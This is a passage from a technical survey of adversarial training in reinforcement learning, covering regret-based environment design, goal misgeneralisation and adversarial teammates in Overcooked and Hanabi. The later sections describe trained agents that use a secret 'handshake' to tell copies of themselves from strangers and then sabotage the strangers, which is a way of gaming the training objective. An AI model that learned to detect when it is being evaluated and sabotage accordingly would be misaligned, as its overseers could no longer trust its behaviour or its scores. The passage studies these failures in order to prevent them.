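
If the maze has no route to the goal, both agents and the adversary receive a reward of 0. Among solvable mazes that the protagonist fails, the adversary receives more reward for easy ones, because the antagonist gets a higher return for a short route. With a limit of 250 steps, the adversary receives 0.96 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps and 0.64 for one that takes 100 steps. Once the protagonist learns to solve the short mazes, the adversary no longer receives a reward for them and has to find longer ones.

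The theoretical guarantee holds at a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist *jointly* best respond to the protagonist, so that no combination of a new task and a new antagonist would raise the regret. The two then act as one player whose payoff is the regret, and the protagonist's payoff is the negative of the regret. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem the protagonist's equilibrium policy minimises the largest regret.

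The word "jointly" matters because an ordinary Nash equilibrium can still include the degenerate strategy. In the matrix game, suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both always play A and the adversary plays E, the degenerate strategy. The regret is 0. If the adversary alone switches to D, both agents earn 0 and the regret is still 0. If the antagonist alone switches to B, it still earns −1 against E. None of the three players can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The regret would rise to 1 only if the adversary switched to D and the antagonist switched to B at the same time. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor.

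### Changing only the payoff

To compare PAIRED with minimax training, Dennis and colleagues removed the antagonist and gave the adversary the negative of the protagonist's return as its reward. The table compares PAIRED's success rates on the two hand-designed test mazes with those of the other methods, using ten trials for each of five training runs.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random layouts |
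|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED and minimax training used the same network designs and learning algorithm (PPO). The researchers searched the same range of settings for both, and for these tests the search selected the same adversary settings. Since the learner stayed the same, its weaknesses alone cannot explain the difference in results. The unreachable goals in the minimax mazes also support this conclusion. So does the hopper task, which remained feasible under the regret adversary at a strength where the minimax adversary drove the return to zero.

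The experiment was not perfectly controlled, because PAIRED's protagonist also trained on regret in the transfer runs. At every step, it received a penalty equal to the antagonist's best return divided by the step limit. If that best return is 0.9, this doubles the existing penalty for taking time. The extra pressure to finish could explain a small part of the gain.

The evidence that PAIRED beats random layouts is much weaker. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, report that the random mazes in the original experiment had at most 25 blocks, while the adversaries could place 50. When both limits were 50, PAIRED did worse than random layouts. When both were 25, the average return over eight test mazes was 0.4 for random layouts, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for minimax. These runs lasted 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the original,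 so PAIRED had less time to train.

### When the antagonist is a poor yardstick

Some of PAIRED's weakness comes from the antagonist. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only has to match it. They trained agents to fill in forms and book flights on websites that the adversary assembled from parts such as text boxes and menus. PAIRED failed to learn because the two agents earned similar rewards early on, which left the estimated regret close to zero and gave the adversary little to learn from.

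Their remedy, Flexible PAIRED, treats whichever agent did better on a website as the antagonist. The regret estimate is

max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' returns. This equals half the absolute difference between them. The adversary therefore gains from any difference, whichever agent is ahead, but still gets nothing when both fail equally. Gur and colleagues added a second term that rewards the adversary for building simpler pages when the better agent's return is negative and fuller ones when it is positive. With both changes, the agents completed more than 80% of the easiest test tasks. The second term relies on the designer's knowledge that more page elements make a website harder.

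In the mazes, however, Dennis and colleagues found that protagonists trained with flexible roles did worse than those trained with ordinary PAIRED. They suspected that an antagonist whose identity keeps changing cannot coordinate with the adversary, and the equilibrium guarantee requires that coordination.

An antagonist can also be too different from the protagonist. Jiang and colleagues had adversaries design tracks for a simulated racing car, and PAIRED's adversary learned to build simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The resulting protagonists could not drive even the simulator's standard tracks. They scored an average of 19 on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, compared with 341 for agents trained on random tracks.

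### Searching for high-regret tasks

Jiang and colleagues got much better results from the regret payoff by replacing the adversary's neural network with a search. Their method, a variant of prioritized level replay (PLR), stores several thousand tasks. About half the time it generates a random task, lets the protagonist play it without learning, and stores the task if its estimated regret is high enough. The rest of the time the protagonist trains on a stored task. After the same 250 million steps, this variant averaged 0.6 on the test mazes, three times PAIRED's score, and it scored 534 on the racing tracks. Both methods aim for minimax regret, so PAIRED's low scores were at least partly due to a failure of learning rather than the objective.

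The original version of PLR also trained the protagonist on the random tasks. Jiang and colleagues show that this can lead the protagonist away from the minimax-regret solution. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks. Two "gamblers" each earn 100 on a single task (task 1 for the first, task 2 for the second) and 0 on all the others. Two "generalists" each earn 52 on one of those two tasks, 0 on the other, and 26 on each of the remaining 998. Choosing between the gamblers at random gives a maximum regret of 50, the lowest possible.

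Suppose half the training tasks come from an adversary that maximises regret, which picks tasks 1 and 2 equally often, and the other half are sampled at random. A gambler then averages about 25 and a generalist 26, so the protagonist learns to be a generalist. If it alternates between the two kinds, it averages 26 on task 1, where 100 was possible, and its largest regret is 74. Jiang and colleagues prove that the largest regret exceeds its minimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of returns, where p is the share of training tasks chosen for regret. At p = 0.5 this bound equals the whole range, so it guarantees nothing.

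Stopping the updates on random tasks removes the problem in theory, and in practice it raised the average maze return from 0.5 to 0.6 and the racing score from 408 to 534. But someone might still prefer the combination, because in the example the generalists earn 26 on 998 tasks where the gamblers earn nothing. This advantage doesn't affect the minimax regret objective, because the regret on those tasks is below the maximum. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) observes that methods of this kind tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random tasks.

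### Regret that no policy can remove

The indifference to tasks below the maximum regret becomes a serious problem when that maximum cannot be reduced. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the protagonist. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the protagonist earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. The protagonist can only guess, which earns 0 on average, while the best policy for each maze earns 1, so the regret is 1. In ordinary mazes the regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps presenting the two T-mazes, although the protagonist has nothing left to learn from them, and ordinary mazes disappear from training.

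This is a new form of degenerate adversary strategy. Each T-maze alone has a large spread, since a policy that always turns the correct way earns 1. In an even mix of the two, every policy that walks to one of the ends earns 0 on average. The adversary is still rewarded because regret compares the protagonist with a different ideal policy in each maze, and no single policy can be ideal in both without seeing which maze it is in. This is a failure of the objective, since the protagonist has already reached the lowest possible worst-case regret.

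Beukman and colleagues demonstrated the consequences in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the protagonist can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. The adversary can also hide the answer, which changes these rewards to 10 and −10. Guessing then earns −9.7 on average, for a regret of 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is at most 2. During training, the adversary rewarded for regret hid the answer almost every time. The protagonist guessed correctly about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate when the answer is hidden, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

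The ReMiDi algorithm solves this problem by continuing after the first game has converged. It first finds a minimax-regret policy and the tasks that the adversary uses against it. It then fixes the protagonist's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those tasks, removes the tasks from the adversary's options, and plays the regret game again with the remaining tasks. In theory, this repeats until no tasks are left. The policy keeps its original worst-case regret throughout, and each round either lowers the worst regret on the remaining tasks or leaves it unchanged.

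In the lever game, ReMiDi matched the other protagonist when the answer was hidden and solved every task where it was visible. Beukman and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots. Some training tasks required walking while the adversary distorted the robot's actions, and others required guessing an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives average returns on undisturbed walking over ten runs. The first two methods search through stored tasks in the same way and differ only in whether they store tasks with high regret or low return.

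| Robot | Regret | Minimax return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

On these tasks, regret was no better than minimax, because both adversaries concentrated on the guessing tasks.

The researchers built these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they note that it has not been a major problem on earlier benchmarks. Their algorithm also requires a way to determine which observations each set of tasks can produce. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their experiments, but a complex simulator would require a learned estimate. Keeping earlier behaviour fixed can also rule out better choices. If an ordinary maze begins with the same view as a T-maze, the protagonist must start it in the same way, even if another opening would be better there.

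### Estimating the best return

Regret-based methods depend on their estimate of the best achievable return. As with FARR, if the estimate is too low, the method overlooks solvable tasks. The estimate can come from the antagonist, but the search methods usually use the highest return the protagonist has achieved on the task or the errors in its predictions of future reward. Both of these depend on the protagonist's past performance, so they are least reliable on tasks it has never solved.

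*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for cheese, but it does worse when the cheese is elsewhere.

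If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, running to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average can therefore leave the mouse with this behaviour. The regret in the rare mazes is close to 1, so an adversary that maximises regret will choose them until the mouse looks for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the agent can see the whole task, any policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on every mix of tasks in the game. The minimum is zero in this case because the agent can act optimally on every task, so a policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε on each task.

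They tested this in three grid worlds by varying the share of revealing tasks, those in which the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour. Random sampling taught the right goal only when such tasks made up at least about 10% of all tasks in two worlds and 1% in the third. The most advanced regret method, which also edits its stored tasks, taught it in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one task in 100,000. But that version calculated the best possible return exactly, using a program written for these grids.

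With estimated returns, the same method did worse than random sampling in one world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training tasks there usually have many chests and few keys, while the revealing tasks have few chests and many keys. With so few chests, the mouse seldom earned a high return in the revealing tasks by accident, so the estimates of their best return stayed low and the adversary underrated them. Editing made this worse by filling the method's store with variations of tasks it had overrated.

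Even with exact regret estimates, this approach would work only if the adversary could reach the revealing tasks and the reward in them reflected what the designer wants. When training contained no revealing tasks, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that training on the worst-case return can fail to prevent goal misgeneralisation when even the best policy earns a low return on some tasks, since the adversary can keep choosing those tasks.

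*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) defines regret as the protagonist's return without an adversary minus its return with one. This definition avoids the need to estimate the best policy, but it gives zero regret to a policy that always fails.

### Convergence, and an alternative to regret

The guarantees for PAIRED and the search methods hold only at an equilibrium, and none of these methods is certain to reach one. Monette and colleagues object that the original analysis of PAIRED assumes a finite set of policies, so it applies to PAIRED's neural networks no better than Shapley's guarantee applies to RARL's.

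Monette and colleagues simplify the adversary until they can prove convergence. It no longer builds tasks, but chooses a probability y_i for each task i in a fixed list. With x for the protagonist's weights, the game is

min over x of [ max over y of ( Σ y_i · Regret(x, i) + τ H(y) ) ].

Here H(y) = −Σ y_i log y_i is the entropy of the adversary's choice, which is highest when all tasks are equally likely, and τ > 0 sets its weight. The entropy term gives the adversary a single best response to each protagonist, and this response changes smoothly as the protagonist learns. The adversary learns much faster than the protagonist, so it stays close to its best response. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' remedy for RARL, in which the adversary finishes adapting before the protagonist takes each small step.

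Under assumptions that include a finite task list and some randomness in the protagonist's actions, at least one policy visited during training is approximately stationary, meaning that small changes to its weights would barely lower its worst-case score. This result is the first convergence guarantee for this kind of environment design, but it does not ensure that the stationary policy is good. A protagonist that fails every task, and would still fail them all after any small change, is also stationary. The stationary policy also may not be the final policy of the run.

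The entropy term reduces the problem of irreducible regret but doesn't solve it. The adversary's best response gives each task a probability proportional to exp(Regret/τ). At τ = 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 appears 37% as often as a T-maze with a regret of 1. Once the protagonist reduces its regret on the ordinary maze to 0.5, that maze appears only 0.7% as often as the T-maze.

In their experiments, the researchers relaxed several of the assumptions. They updated the protagonist with PPO and usually kept replacing low-scoring tasks with new ones. They also tried choosing tasks by learnability instead of regret. For tasks that end in success or failure, learnability is the variance p(1 − p), where p is the protagonist's success rate. Computing it doesn't require an estimate of the best return.

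Neither regret nor learnability was the better score everywhere. In simple mazes, where regret can be computed exactly, the regret version was clearly the strongest on the hardest solvable mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks where regret must be approximated, the method beat earlier ones by a wide margin, but only when it used learnability. This fits the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which regret worked well with exact values and could fail with estimates.

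An adversary that maximizes learnability can also get stuck on tasks with irreducible regret. A protagonist that guesses which way to turn in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability score even though there is nothing to learn. The convergence proof does not cover this adversary, because its game with the protagonist is no longer zero-sum.

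## Adversarial partners that sabotage shared tasks

An adversarial teammate in a cooperative game acts throughout the episode and can react to the protagonist, whereas an adversary that builds mazes finishes before the protagonist starts. Researchers want adversaries in cooperative games because ordinary training produces agents that fail with unfamiliar partners.

The ordinary method is self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself or with a partner that learns alongside it. In a zero-sum game, self-play exposes weaknesses because each player gains by exploiting the other's. Lauffer and colleagues point out that in a cooperative game it hides them. Exploiting a partner's weakness lowers the shared score, so both players learn to avoid it instead of fixing it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from the kitchen game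 Overcooked. Two cooks may settle on a convention in which one always brings onions to the other from the right. If a human brings them from the left, the second cook faces a situation it has never encountered.

The loss can be very large in the card game Hanabi, where players build a stack for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point per card. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Good teams therefore give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now". *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test of cooperation. According to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), the agents that Bard and colleagues trained scored 20 to 22 points out of 25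 in self-play, but only 0 to 5 in cross-play, where an agent plays with a separately trained partner.

### Refusing to cooperate

An adversary could expose these weaknesses, but the easiest way for a teammate to lower the score is to stop cooperating. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own incentive in the underlying game because the training objective rewards it for doing so. The cook that blocks the plate dispenser is an example, since its own score falls to zero along with its partner's.

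For the protagonist, a partner who blocks the dispenser throughout the episode is as bad as a sealed goal in a maze. No agent could reach the sealed goal, but two willing cooks could still serve soup in the sabotaged kitchen, because the plates and the stove are all within reach. A program that checked whether the kitchen was usable would therefore find nothing wrong.

Adversarial diversity was an attempt to get useful partners by requiring each one to play well with somebody. It trains a set of agents that score highly in self-play and poorly in cross-play with one another. The low cross-play scores should indicate that the agents follow different conventions, and a protagonist that trains with all of them should then cope with more kinds of stranger. Charakorn and colleagues proposed one version, LIPO, in 2023, and Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, studied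 a simpler one. If J(π, π′) is the shared return when π plays with π′, a new agent π is trained to maximise

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*),

where π* is an existing agent and α sets how much low cross-play counts.

An agent can satisfy this objective without finding a different convention. Sarkar and colleagues describe how this could happen in Overcooked:

1. At the start, the agent puts a plate in an odd place, which costs the team very little time.
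2. It watches how its partner responds. A copy of itself picks up the plate, while a stranger carries on fetching onions.
3. If the plate moves, the agent cooks normally, so its self-play return stays high.
4. If the plate stays where it is, the agent wrecks the game, for instance by standing idle until the end, so its cross-play return is close to zero.

The opening signal is called a handshake. The sabotage doesn't reduce the agent's reward in self-play, because a copy of the agent never leaves the plate lying there.

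An example with invented numbers shows why training favours the handshake. Suppose any two competent cooks earn 200 together, using a handshake reduces their reward by 5, and α is 1. An agent that cooks like everyone else scores 200 − 200 = 0 on the objective. An agent with a truly different convention earns only 50 with strangers, so it scores 200 − 50 = 150. An agent that cooks like everyone else but uses a handshake and sabotages strangers scores 195 − 0 = 195. Sabotage scores highest of the three, so this is an objective failure.

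Cui and colleagues observed the same behaviour in Hanabi. Their baseline agents played three quarters of their training games with themselves and the rest with an existing agent, with rewards inverted in the latter games. They scored about 23.9 in self-play and at most 0.01 with the agent they had trained against. Hanabi makes sabotage easy because each wrongly played card costs a life, and a team that loses three lives scores zero. The baseline agents played cards that earlier hints had already shown to be unplayable between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game, compared with about 0.06 times for a normal agent in self-play. They also played such cards with partners they had never trained against, which suggests that they had learned to recognise unfamiliar partners in general.

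Low cross-play returns can be a poor criterion for choosing training partners even when none of them sabotage the task. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which agents head for the corners of a grid. Four partners that cover all four corners score 36 − 48α on LIPO's objective. Four partners that cover only two corners, two per corner, score 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. A protagonist trained with the second set would never practise with partners who prefer the other two corners.

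### Why regret does not remove the incentive

In a maze, the protagonist and the antagonist face the same walls, so an adversary rewarded for regret (as in PAIRED) gains nothing by sealing off the goal. An adversarial teammate, however, can use a handshake to tell the two apart, cooperating with the antagonist when the handshake succeeds and sabotaging the protagonist when it fails. The antagonist's return is high and the protagonist's is zero, so the estimated regret is close to its maximum. Adversarial diversity has the same flaw because an agent can use a handshake to cooperate with its own copy and sabotage other partners.

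A protagonist that knew the handshake would do well with this teammate, so the teammate is not degenerate over the whole episode. But once the handshake has failed, every policy earns the same for the rest of the episode, so the protagonist can learn something only if it happens to complete the handshake. If that takes five particular moves in a row, with six moves to choose from each time, random play succeeds in one episode out of 7,776. Even then, the protagonist has only learned a sequence of moves that no human partner would require.

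*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring the teammate to be competent at the start of the game is not enough. In its example, a robot cook in a narrow kitchen stops for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. A partner that keeps its distance scores well, so the robot meets this requirement. Once the robot has stopped, though, it blocks the corridor and nobody can finish a dish. The robot might have learned to stop from an objective that puts safety first, or from the regret objective, since stopping lowers the protagonist's return but not that of the robot's best partner. Wang and colleagues therefore treat sabotage as a property of the objective rather than of the behaviour.

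### Hiding who the partner is

If an agent sabotages only strangers, one remedy is to keep it from recognizing them. ADVERSITY, a method by Cui and colleagues, does this in Hanabi. The agent plays its real training games with itself, but the algorithm scores each of its moves in an imagined continuation of the game. With a probability of at most 25%, the partner in that continuation is the existing agent and the reward is inverted. Otherwise, the partner is the agent itself. The partner is chosen at random for each move, so the agent can't infer who it will be from earlier play.

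The imagined continuation also changes the hidden cards. When the partner is the existing agent, the algorithm samples hidden cards that would be plausible if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves. This rewards the new agent for moves that the existing agent would misread. To discourage arbitrary signals, training starts from the assumption that past moves were random, so a hint conveys only what it literally reveals. The agent then builds conventions from this starting point in several stages.

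Cui and colleagues trained three new agents against each of four existing ones. Rank Bot tends to give hints about rank, Color Bot tends to give hints about colour, Clone Bot imitates humans, and OBL was trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. The table gives the new agents' average scores with the existing agent they were trained against and with new agents from other runs of the same method.

| Existing agent | Baseline: with existing agent | Baseline: across runs | ADVERSITY: with existing agent | ADVERSITY: across runs |
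|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.94 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.36 | 2.98 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 6.22 | 7.48 | 21.38 |
| OBL | 0.00 | 3.39 | 9.07 | 8.33 |

ADVERSITY's agents scored about 24 in self-play and knowingly played an unplayable card at most 0.10 times per game. The agents trained to differ from Rank Bot used colour hints to mark playable cards. One of them scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with Color Bot, which it had not trained with. The corresponding baseline agent scored about 1 with Color Bot. So ADVERSITY's agent had learned a different convention that worked with another partner.

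The method takes a lot of compute, and the scores across runs show that agents trained against Color Bot and OBL did not settle on a single convention. It also requires players to take turns and see each other's moves. Sarkar and colleagues add that it would not work in games like Overcooked, where both players see everything, so there are no hidden facts to reinterpret.

Their own method, CoMeDi, hides the partner's identity by changing the situations in which the agent has to cooperate. It adds a third kind of practice, called mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the algorithm picks actions from self-play or cross-play at random, and it then switches to self-play without notice. Only the second part counts towards the return. A plate that nobody picked up might now be followed by ordinary self-play, where sabotage would lower the agent's reward. The full objective is

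J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_M(π, π*),

where J_M is the return from mixed-play, β is its weight, and π* is the earlier agent that cooperates best with π. CoMeDi trains its agents one at a time and freezes the earlier ones. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that this is more stable than LIPO's practice of training them all at once.

Sarkar and colleagues varied β in a game in which two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they earn the most by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table describes the second agent trained at each value of β.

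| β | Self-play return | Cross-play return with first agent | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the agent sometimes sabotaged the game by walking off the line. With a mixed-play weight of β = 0.5, it had a perfect self-play return and still differed from the first agent, but at β = 1 it often copied the first agent's moves. The designer therefore has to choose a β that prevents sabotage without removing diversity.

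In Overcooked, the researchers trained one protagonist on a set of CoMeDi agents and another on a set made without mixed-play. Twenty-five people then played with both. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the average score was 3.68 with the first protagonist, 2.48 with the second, 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner. It is less clear how much the variety of conventions contributed. Of the eight conventions in the set, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first, which came from ordinary self-play. Three others matched almost nothing that people did. Hiding the partner's identity does not remove every reason for sabotage, and Lauffer and colleagues later found CoMeDi agents that still sabotaged their partners.

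### Drawing partners from a generative model

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, prevent the adversary from teaching a partner to sabotage. Their method, GOAT, first trains a neural network on recorded games between simulated cooks. The network learns to summarise a style of play as a short list of numbers and to produce a partner's actions from such a list. The researchers then freeze the network, so the adversary can only choose which numbers to feed in. It can choose among the partners the network can imitate but cannot teach them a new handshake. Villin and colleagues limit the adversary in a similar way with a fixed list of partners, but GOAT's network can also blend the styles it has learned.

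The adversary's reward is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score that partner gets with the protagonist, which is an estimate of regret. To test whether the frozen network was enough alone, Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a version with the plain minimax objective. That adversary mostly chose partners from one low-scoring group, including one that stood still in a corner, and the protagonist trained with it did worse. The network therefore does not guarantee that its partners will cook. The regret objective discourages idle partners because two of them score nothing together, so the estimated regret is not positive.

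In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method, GAMMA, in a kitchen where players could cook with onions or tomatoes. In a simpler kitchen, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score. GAMMA uses the same kind of network but samples partners at random, so the difference in the harder kitchen is good evidence for choosing partners adversarially.

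GOAT can prepare the protagonist only for styles of play that the network has learned. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how well the network is trained and how much data it has. The regret estimate may also miss useful partners. A cook that delivers soup but never prepares it would earn nothing when paired with a copy of itself. GOAT would estimate no regret for this partner, even though a protagonist that prepared the soup could do well with it.

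### Measuring regret from every state

Wang and colleagues let the teammate learn freely but measure regret throughout the game, and not only from the start. Let V*(s) be the best return that any partner could get with the teammate from state s onwards, and let Regret(s) be V*(s) minus the protagonist's return from s. In their method, ROTATE, the teammate maximises

E_X[ Regret(s) + λ₁V*(s) ] + E_S[ Regret(s) + λ₂V*(s) ].

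E_X averages over states that occur when the teammate plays with the protagonist, and E_S averages over states that occur when it plays with the teammate's own best partner. Once the teammate has ruined a game, V* is at its lowest and the regret from that point is zero. But ruining the game still raises the regret measured from earlier states, so the λ terms also reward the teammate for remaining a good partner to some agent.

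To estimate these quantities, the algorithm often starts a game with the protagonist and swaps in the teammate's best partner halfway through, much as CoMeDi does in mixed-play. Each round trains a new teammate and adds it to a store. The protagonist then trains with teammates sampled uniformly from the store, because concentrating on the hardest ones could leave it training repeatedly with partners whose regret it cannot reduce.

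One test for sabotage used a five-step game with two cooperative actions and a third that ends the game with a reward of −1. A teammate rewarded for regret from the start of the game almost always chose to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's teammate almost never chose that action.

They then tested each protagonist in five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, using 9 to 13 competent partners per task, none of which it had trained with. The table gives the average return for the Overcooked kitchens and the percentage of apples collected for the foraging game.

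| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

The minimax protagonist did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to work alone and a hostile partner can do less harm. It did worst in the foraging game and in Forced Coordination, where the players depend on each other. PAIRED beat minimax on four of the six tasks, so regret helped even with teammates, but PAIRED fell well short of ROTATE. Some of that gap may arise because PAIRED trained all its agents together, whereas ROTATE trained a new teammate and a new best partner in every round, which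 Wang and colleagues suspect gives more varied conventions.

ROTATE guarantees the teammate's competence only on average over states, so the teammate may still sabotage the task in some of them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are also hard to choose. Intermediate weights worked best in Counter Circuit, while higher ones kept improving results in the foraging game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that more competent teammates make better training partners.

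A small game from their paper suggests why they might not. The protagonist chooses a row, the teammate chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

In this matrix game, a teammate rewarded for regret will choose Y, the column with the lower returns. However, the protagonist can learn to prefer A only when the teammate chooses Y. If the teammate's payoff is regret plus λ times the best achievable return, any λ above 0.25 makes X the better choice for the teammate, whatever the protagonist does. The teammate is then as competent as possible, but the protagonist has no reason to learn the difference between A and B.

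### Choosing partners by what they can teach

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) avoids training an adversary. The method creates many partners by mixing the protagonist's own policy with random behaviour that favours some actions over others. It then selects partners by learnability, the variance of the protagonist's results, so it does not select a partner that ruins every game. The partners are not rewarded for low scores, so they also have no incentive to develop a handshake.

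In a 2026 version of the work, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report strong results in Overcooked and the foraging game. In their study with human players, the protagonist earned higher returns than agents trained with the other methods, and people found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The method can also choose the kitchen layout and the partner together if a program can generate layouts.

The partner acts partly at random, so high variance can come from luck, as in the T-mazes. The partners are also built from the protagonist's own policy, so the protagonist may never encounter a fully developed convention that differs from its own. In Hanabi, for instance, adding random moves to an agent that uses rank hints is unlikely to produce a partner that consistently uses colour hints.

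## Requiring the adversary to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues try to prevent self-sabotage by restricting the adversary's strategies. They still train the adversary to lower the protagonist's return, but they allow only strategies that could make sense for a player who wanted a high score. The adversary's strategy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. The researchers call this rationality-preserving policy optimization (RPO).

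Let U(μ, ν) be the adversary's own return in the underlying game, before training adds any adversarial goal. The constraint allows a strategy ν if some partner policy μ′ exists for which

U(μ′, ν) ≥ U(μ′, ν′) for every other strategy ν′.

The policy μ′ can differ from the protagonist's, and the protagonist never has to play it.

In the matrix game with the ruinous column E, if the partner plays A with probability q, the adversary receives q for C, 1 − q for D and −1 for E. Either q or 1 − q is at least 0.5, so E is never a best response and the constraint excludes it. The constraint allows C and D because C is the best response to A and D is the best response to B. Against a protagonist that always plays A, the adversary now plays D, and the return is 0. The protagonist can learn from D, unlike from E, because playing B more often would raise its return. At the only equilibrium, the protagonist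 mixes A and B evenly, which guarantees it 0.5 against any allowed strategy.

The constraint changes nothing in a zero-sum game, where U is the negative of the protagonist's return, because the strategy that hurts a protagonist most is also the adversary's best response to that protagonist. The constraint therefore cannot rule out sealed mazes or overwhelming pushes in such a game. It could help when the adversary represents other drivers, who have destinations of their own and lose from a crash, but not when it represents something without goals, such as a snowstorm.

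The constraint also doesn't reduce the protagonist's caution when a rational adversary can cause it. When Lauffer and colleagues added the constraint to the game of chicken, the adversary still always pressed on and the protagonist still always yielded.

### Training through a manipulator

Listing every best response is impossible in a game like Overcooked, so the researchers enforce the constraint indirectly, with an algorithm called Rational Policy Gradient (RPG). The adversary, which the paper calls a base agent, trains to raise its own return instead of lowering the protagonist's. It does this in a separate copy of the game, where its partner is an extra policy called the manipulator. The manipulator earns reward when the adversary and the protagonist do badly together. It never plays with the protagonist, so it can affect how well the two do only by changing what the adversary learns.

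Each update has five steps:

1. Copy the adversary's weights.
2. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take N gradient steps that raise the copy's own return. These are the lookahead steps.
3. Let the updated copy play with the protagonist, and record the protagonist's return.
4. Adjust the manipulator's weights to lower that return, by working out how its behaviour in step 2 changed what the copy learned.
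5. Discard the copy. The real adversary takes one ordinary step towards a higher return with the manipulator, and the protagonist takes one towards a higher return with the adversary.

After training, the researchers also discard the manipulator.

The matrix game shows what step 4 involves. Suppose the manipulator plays A with probability m, and the adversary plays C, D and E with probabilities c, d and e. The adversary's return is cm + d(1 − m) − e. If it takes one gradient step of size η directly on its probabilities, they become

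c′ = c + ηm,  d′ = d + η(1 − m),  e′ = e − η.

The protagonist, which plays A with probability q, then earns c′q + d′(1 − q) − e′. The derivative of this return with respect to m is η(2q − 1). If the protagonist plays A more than half the time, the derivative is positive, so the manipulator lowers m and plays B more. The adversary then learns to play D, which is the best response to B and gives this protagonist a lower return than C does. The probability of E falls by η whatever the manipulator does. Without the lookahead step, the protagonist's return would be cq + d(1 − q) − e, which does not depend on m, so the manipulator would have no gradient.

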